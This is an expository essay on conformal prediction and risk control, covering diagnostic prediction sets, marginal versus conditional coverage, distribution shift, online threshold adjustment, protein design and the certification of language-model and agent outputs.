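*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which clinicians described two uses for a list of possible diagnoses. They would use it to rule out conditions that made a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients with serious conditions who should stay in hospital. The first is close to the use that Bates and colleagues had in mind for the MRI list.

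Hullman and colleagues argue that sets are poorly suited to such decisions because they don't show which of the listed answers is more likely. A list of "normal" and "stroke" looks the same whether the chance of stroke is 2% or 60%. A doctor with a reliable probability could weigh it against the cost of another test. With only the list, the doctor has no single best way to keep the average loss low.

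A doctor who wants to guard against the worst case can choose the action whose worst outcome across the listed diagnoses is least bad. That may suit an emergency department. But the heavy penalty in the MRI example puts stroke on the list even when its probability is very low, so a doctor who followed this strategy could test most patients for it.

People may also misread the guarantee by applying the 95% to each prediction set. It is an average over all sets, and sets that leave out the most common condition may be wrong much more than 5% of the time. In one of Hullman and colleagues' examples, three conditions have starting probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% prediction set contains only the second and third. Someone misreading the guarantee would naturally give the missing condition 5% and divide the other 95% in proportion to the starting probabilities, with 63% for the second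 condition and 32% for the third. The doctor may also have information that the model lacks, such as how the patient behaved in the consulting room, and the guarantee doesn't account for it.

The experimental evidence is more favourable to sets. Hullman and colleagues cite Straitouri and Rodriguez (2023), who found that people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from a prediction set. In another image-labelling study, with about 1,000 possible labels, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some participants made their own judgement first and then checked it against the set, while others used the set to narrow down the options. Hullman and colleagues accept that a set can save effort when there are many options.

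These results may not apply to diagnosis. A person who must choose from within the set is wrong whenever the set misses the truth, so 90% coverage limits their accuracy to 90%. This restriction can help someone who would otherwise do much worse, but it would hold back a specialist who is right 95% of the time. A shorter list also helps less when a doctor has only a few diagnoses to choose from, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* concludes that the method may have little practical value in medical tasks with few classes. Hullman and colleagues expect people to use sets differently as the task and the stakes change, so they warn against taking any one experiment as proof that a particular coverage level or algorithm is best for people in general.

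## What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantees limit only the average error over all cases, so a method can satisfy them and still fail everyone in a particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups. Group A is 90% of the population, and its prediction sets always contain the truth. Group B is the other 10%, and its sets never do. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds.

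Statisticians call this average guarantee *marginal coverage*. A patient would rather have *conditional coverage*, a probability of at least 90% for every possible input, and so for every kind of patient.

The basic score, one minus the model's probability for a diagnosis, gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. Their alternative, *adaptive prediction sets*, adds diagnoses from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.95, a scan that the model rates 97% normal gets one diagnosis, while a scan with 40%, 30%, 15% and 12% for its four leading diagnoses gets all four. This method should spread the errors more evenly across groups, but the theorem still guarantees only average coverage.

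### Why no method can cover every kind of case

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in their draft textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, that useful conditional coverage is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem applies when there is practically no chance of seeing exactly the same input twice, as with brain scans.

Suppose a method guarantees 90% conditional coverage for any population. For any scan and any diagnosis, however absurd the match, we can alter the population slightly so that one patient in a billion has exactly that scan and that diagnosis. In the altered population, everyone with that exact scan has that diagnosis, so the method must list it for that scan at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 calibration scans have at most one chance in a million of including such a patient, so the calibration data almost never show which population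 they came from. The method must therefore list the absurd diagnosis for that scan almost 90% of the time in the original population too. Because the same argument works however rare these patients are, the figure must in fact be at least 90%.

Since the scan and the diagnosis were arbitrary, the method must give each possible diagnosis at least a 90% chance of being listed for any scan. With ten possible diagnoses, the average list has at least nine, which is no better than split conformal prediction with a model that outputs pure noise. If the answer is a number, the interval is infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A rule that ignores the data and lists every possible answer 90% of the time, and otherwise returns an empty list, does just as well.

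The theorem applies to well-behaved populations as well as strange ones, because the method has to guard against unusual patients everywhere. A hospital that wants more than an average guarantee must therefore either assume something about its patients, such as that similar scans tend to have similar diagnoses, or settle for a weaker guarantee than it wanted.

### Calibrating by group or by class

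One weaker guarantee is 90% coverage within each of a few groups. The hospital defines the groups without looking at the calibration data, then calculates a separate threshold for each. If exchangeability holds overall, it also holds within each group, so the usual proof applies to each one.

The hospital can also calibrate separately for each true diagnosis, which protects patients with a rare disease. A new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the software checks the score for each possible diagnosis against a threshold calculated from past patients who had it. It lists "stroke", for example, if the score for stroke is no higher than the threshold for stroke.

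Both remedies divide up the calibration data. If group B supplies 100 of the hospital's 1,000 scans, its coverage will typically be between about 84% and 96%, compared with 88% to 92% for a threshold based on all 1,000. If only ten scans show a stroke, coverage for stroke patients has an 11% chance of being below 80%. With eight or fewer, the software must put stroke on every list to guarantee 90% coverage.

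This would have happened in Li and colleagues' lung cancer test. Calibrating separately on deaths would have guaranteed 90% coverage among the patients who died. But at the study's death rate, only about seven of its 31 calibration patients would have died. With so few deaths, every prediction set would have contained "dies", and the system could not have released anyone without review.

The number of groups also grows quickly. Five age bands, two sexes and four scanners make 40 groups, with an average of 25 scans each. Even with this many groups, all the errors in one group could fall on one kind of patient. Bates lists a 2023 paper, written with Tiffany Ding and others, on class-by-class coverage when there are many classes.

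Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend checking for uneven coverage after calibration. One way is to measure coverage in each group on fresh labelled data and take the lowest figure, which would be zero in the example with groups A and B. Another is to sort cases by the size of their prediction sets, so the user doesn't have to choose the groups.

However, the lowest figure is hard to interpret when the groups are small. If the hospital checks its 40 groups with 25 fresh scans each, and true coverage is 90% in all of them, there is a 98% chance that at least one group will show coverage of 80% or less. A low figure is therefore a reason to collect more data on that group before concluding that the method fails there.

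### Rare and very costly failures

Bates and colleagues suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a risk of 10%, a few thousand for 1%, and 10,000 for 0.1%. Their rule of thumb is that the upper confidence bound should be within 10% of the true risk.

For errors that are either right or wrong, 10,000 cases are far too few to meet that standard. A hospital with a true error rate of 0.1% would expect ten errors in 10,000 cases, and the exact 90% upper bound for ten errors is 0.154%. Bringing the bound within 10% of the true rate would take roughly 190,000 cases. With 10,000, the hospital can certify a limit of 0.1% only if it sees five errors or fewer, so it needs a threshold with an error rate of about half the limit. The suggested figures come from simulations that included graded losses, some of which vary much less and need fewer cases.

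A risk of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 errors in a million uses. To certify an error rate of at most one in a million with 90% confidence, a hospital would need about 2.3 million calibration cases with no errors. Few medical datasets are that large, so for errors this rare the hospital would need other evidence of safety.

Bates and colleagues prove that if the loss has no upper limit, no finite sample can give a useful bound on the average loss without further assumptions. A disaster too rare to appear in the calibration data may cause a loss large enough to dominate the average. They suggest assuming a limit on how widely losses vary relative to their average. Most of their methods instead give the loss a maximum, such as the 100 for a missed stroke, but the user then has to decide how bad the worst outcome can be.

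### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

In their tutorial's abstract, Angelopoulos and Bates promise guarantees "even without distributional assumptions or model assumptions". Their theorem assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are drawn independently from the same distribution. These are consistent if the abstract means only that the distribution can have any shape. But a hospital administrator could easily read it to mean that the guarantee still holds after a change of scanner, which it may not. The 2026 textbook describes the method more carefully, as having "minimal assumptions on the distribution of the data".

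Bates and colleagues point out that only the calibration and new cases need to share a distribution, so the training data can come from anywhere. A hospital can buy a model trained abroad and calibrate it on its own patients, as in conformal triage. But the guarantee may not hold if the patient population changes after calibration.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a hospital that calibrates a model on equal numbers of infants and adults, then uses it on patients of whom 5% are infants. If the relation between scans and diseases stays the same (a *covariate shift*), the hospital can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. Each infant's score gets a weight of 0.1 (5% divided by 50%) and each adult's a weight of 1.9. The threshold is then roughly the score below which 90% of the total weight lies.

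Uneven weights reduce the effective amount of data, so the 1,000 scans in this example are worth about 550 equally weighted ones. If 5% of the hospital's calibration scans had come from infants and it then used the model in a children's ward where 95% of patients were infants, the scans would be worth only about 55. The weights also have to be right. The hospital can easily count age groups, but if it changes scanners, nobody knows exactly how much more likely the new one makes each possible image. Angelopoulos and Bates call a known covariate shift "a somewhat restricted case".

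They suggest giving recent cases more weight when the data drift slowly in an unknown way. The coverage guarantee then falls by at most twice the weighted average distance between the old distributions and the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average distance of 0.02 would lower a 90% guarantee to 86%. The hospital can't know this distance exactly, so it can't know how far the guarantee has fallen.

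**Online adjustment.** If the hospital learns the true diagnosis after each case, it can keep adjusting the threshold. It loosens the threshold by 0.9 of a small step after a miss and tightens it by 0.1 of a step after a success. These moves balance when one case in ten is a miss. For scores between 0 and 1 and a step of 0.01, the miss rate over 10,000 patients is guaranteed to be within about one percentage point of 10%, however the patients or scanners change.

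That result follows from arithmetic alone. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calls the same property of a related rule "an algebraic property of the update". The result covers only the long-run average, so the software could miss every stroke in the week after a scanner change and still meet the guarantee by producing very long lists later. Bates has co-written papers on online risk control (2023) and on online conformal prediction with steps that shrink over time (2024).

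### When a model chooses its next data

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study a shift that the model itself causes. An engineer measures the fitness of some proteins (a desired property, such as how brightly they glow). She trains a model on the results and uses it to propose a new protein with higher predicted fitness. The new protein is unlike the measured ones because she used the model to choose it, and that choice depends on the same data she would use to judge the model's errors.

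For each possible fitness value of the new protein, their method adds the protein to the data as if that value had been measured. It then leaves out each protein in turn, retrains the model on the rest and scores the error on the one left out. It weights each score by how likely the design procedure, run on the remaining data, would have been to propose the left-out protein, divided by how likely that protein was to appear in the original data. The prediction set contains every value for which the new protein's score is no higher than the weighted 90% threshold.

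The guarantee holds for any model, even though the model chose the new protein. It requires the relation between a protein's sequence and its fitness to stay fixed, which is reasonable because nature determines it. The engineer must also be able to calculate both probabilities in the weights. Coverage is still marginal, meaning it is averaged over possible datasets and designs, so it isn't a guarantee about any one protein.

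Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the sets to choose a design procedure that balances high predicted fitness against low uncertainty. But Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that such sets are valid for a procedure fixed in advance. Using them to select the procedure creates a further dependence on the data, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. An engineer can still use the sets to compare procedures, but she would need fresh data or a different method to get a guarantee for the one she chooses.

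### Language models and agents

Bates's MIT course, *Uncertainty Quantification with AI* (2026), and the ICML workshop he co-organised both covered language models and agents. The workshop's themes were shifting data, monitoring that stays valid however often someone checks the results, and interacting agents reporting their uncertainty to one another. The organisers also asked for guarantees that apply to a whole chain of models.

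Guarantees weaken when steps are chained. If each of ten steps is right with a probability of at least 95%, the guarantee for the whole chain is only 50%, because the errors could all fall on different runs. A 90% guarantee for the chain would require 99% at each step. Each step's guarantee also assumes inputs like those used to calibrate it, and changing an earlier step can alter the inputs that later steps receive.

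Kotte examined when single outputs from language models can be certified at all. The tasks included extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The system uses a confidence score to decide whether to give or withhold each answer, aiming to keep the average error among the answers given below a target. The procedure is essentially Learn then Test with fixed-sequence testing.

When a model's average error is above the target, it has to withhold some answers. Kotte's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had an average error of 24% on one name-extraction task. To reach 10%, it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers even if the confidence score picked out the worst ones perfectly, and more with a weaker score.

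Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of 20% or stricter, and could certify between 51 and 80 of them, depending on the statistical bound. None of those certified exceeded its target on test data in the main run. The models were open-weight, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and average error fell with size, so stronger models should qualify more often.

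When Kotte calibrated the confidence threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error exceeded the certified target in 14 of 16 cases. Online adjustment also failed in 14, but this comparison deserves little weight because the printed update rule lowers the threshold after errors, which makes the system answer more often when it should answer less. A monitor that withheld answers until it had enough evidence never exceeded the target, but it needed the correct answer even for outputs it had withheld.

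Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, offers a simpler certificate. The user asks a system each question several times and takes the most common answer. A person then checks 50 to 100 of these answers. The "reliability level" is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number checked. GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on school mathematics problems.

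Mouzouni describes this level as a lower bound that needs no assumptions about the data distribution, but it requires future questions to resemble the checked ones and is a lower bound only on average over possible samples. A system that is right 94% of the time would receive a level above 94% in about 42% of samples of 50 questions. Despite the paper's title, the experiments used single questions and answers, with no agents acting over several turns.

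In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Park and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a user and operates tools. They checked whether common measures of a model's uncertainty were higher on tasks the agent later failed. When they compared a failed task with a successful one, the measures were higher for the failed task between 47% and 69% of the time. Guessing would identify the failed task 50% of the time.

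The guarantee still holds when the measure of uncertainty is weak, but the system must withhold more tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 51% of the retail tasks. By Kotte's formula, a 10% failure target would require withholding at least 43% of tasks with a perfect measure of uncertainty, and all of them with a useless one. Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5% of the telecom tasks, so it could meet the same target without withholding any. For agents like these, improving the success rate may reduce withholding more than refining the calibration would.

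Withholding the final answer may also come too late, since an agent can book a flight or change a database before it finishes. Prinster and colleagues control the actions themselves. They start with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) already known to be safe, and record what happens when an agent follows it. They then cap how many times more likely a new policy can make any action than the safe policy does. The cap starts low and rises while the reweighted losses stay within the user's limit. The agent draws actions from one of the policies and randomly rejects some to enforce the cap.

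The agent can calculate its probability of taking each action under both policies, which removes a major obstacle to reweighting. In simulated molecule design, a moderate limit on risk even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work. The language-model experiment used a related method to filter false claims out of answers to medical questions.

The approach requires a safe policy to start from and assumes that the world will respond to a given action as it did before. That assumption holds for molecules, whose properties don't depend on who proposes them. It may fail for an agent that handles refunds, because customers who learn how the agent handles them may change what they ask for. The records from the safe policy would then no longer show how risky the agent's actions are.
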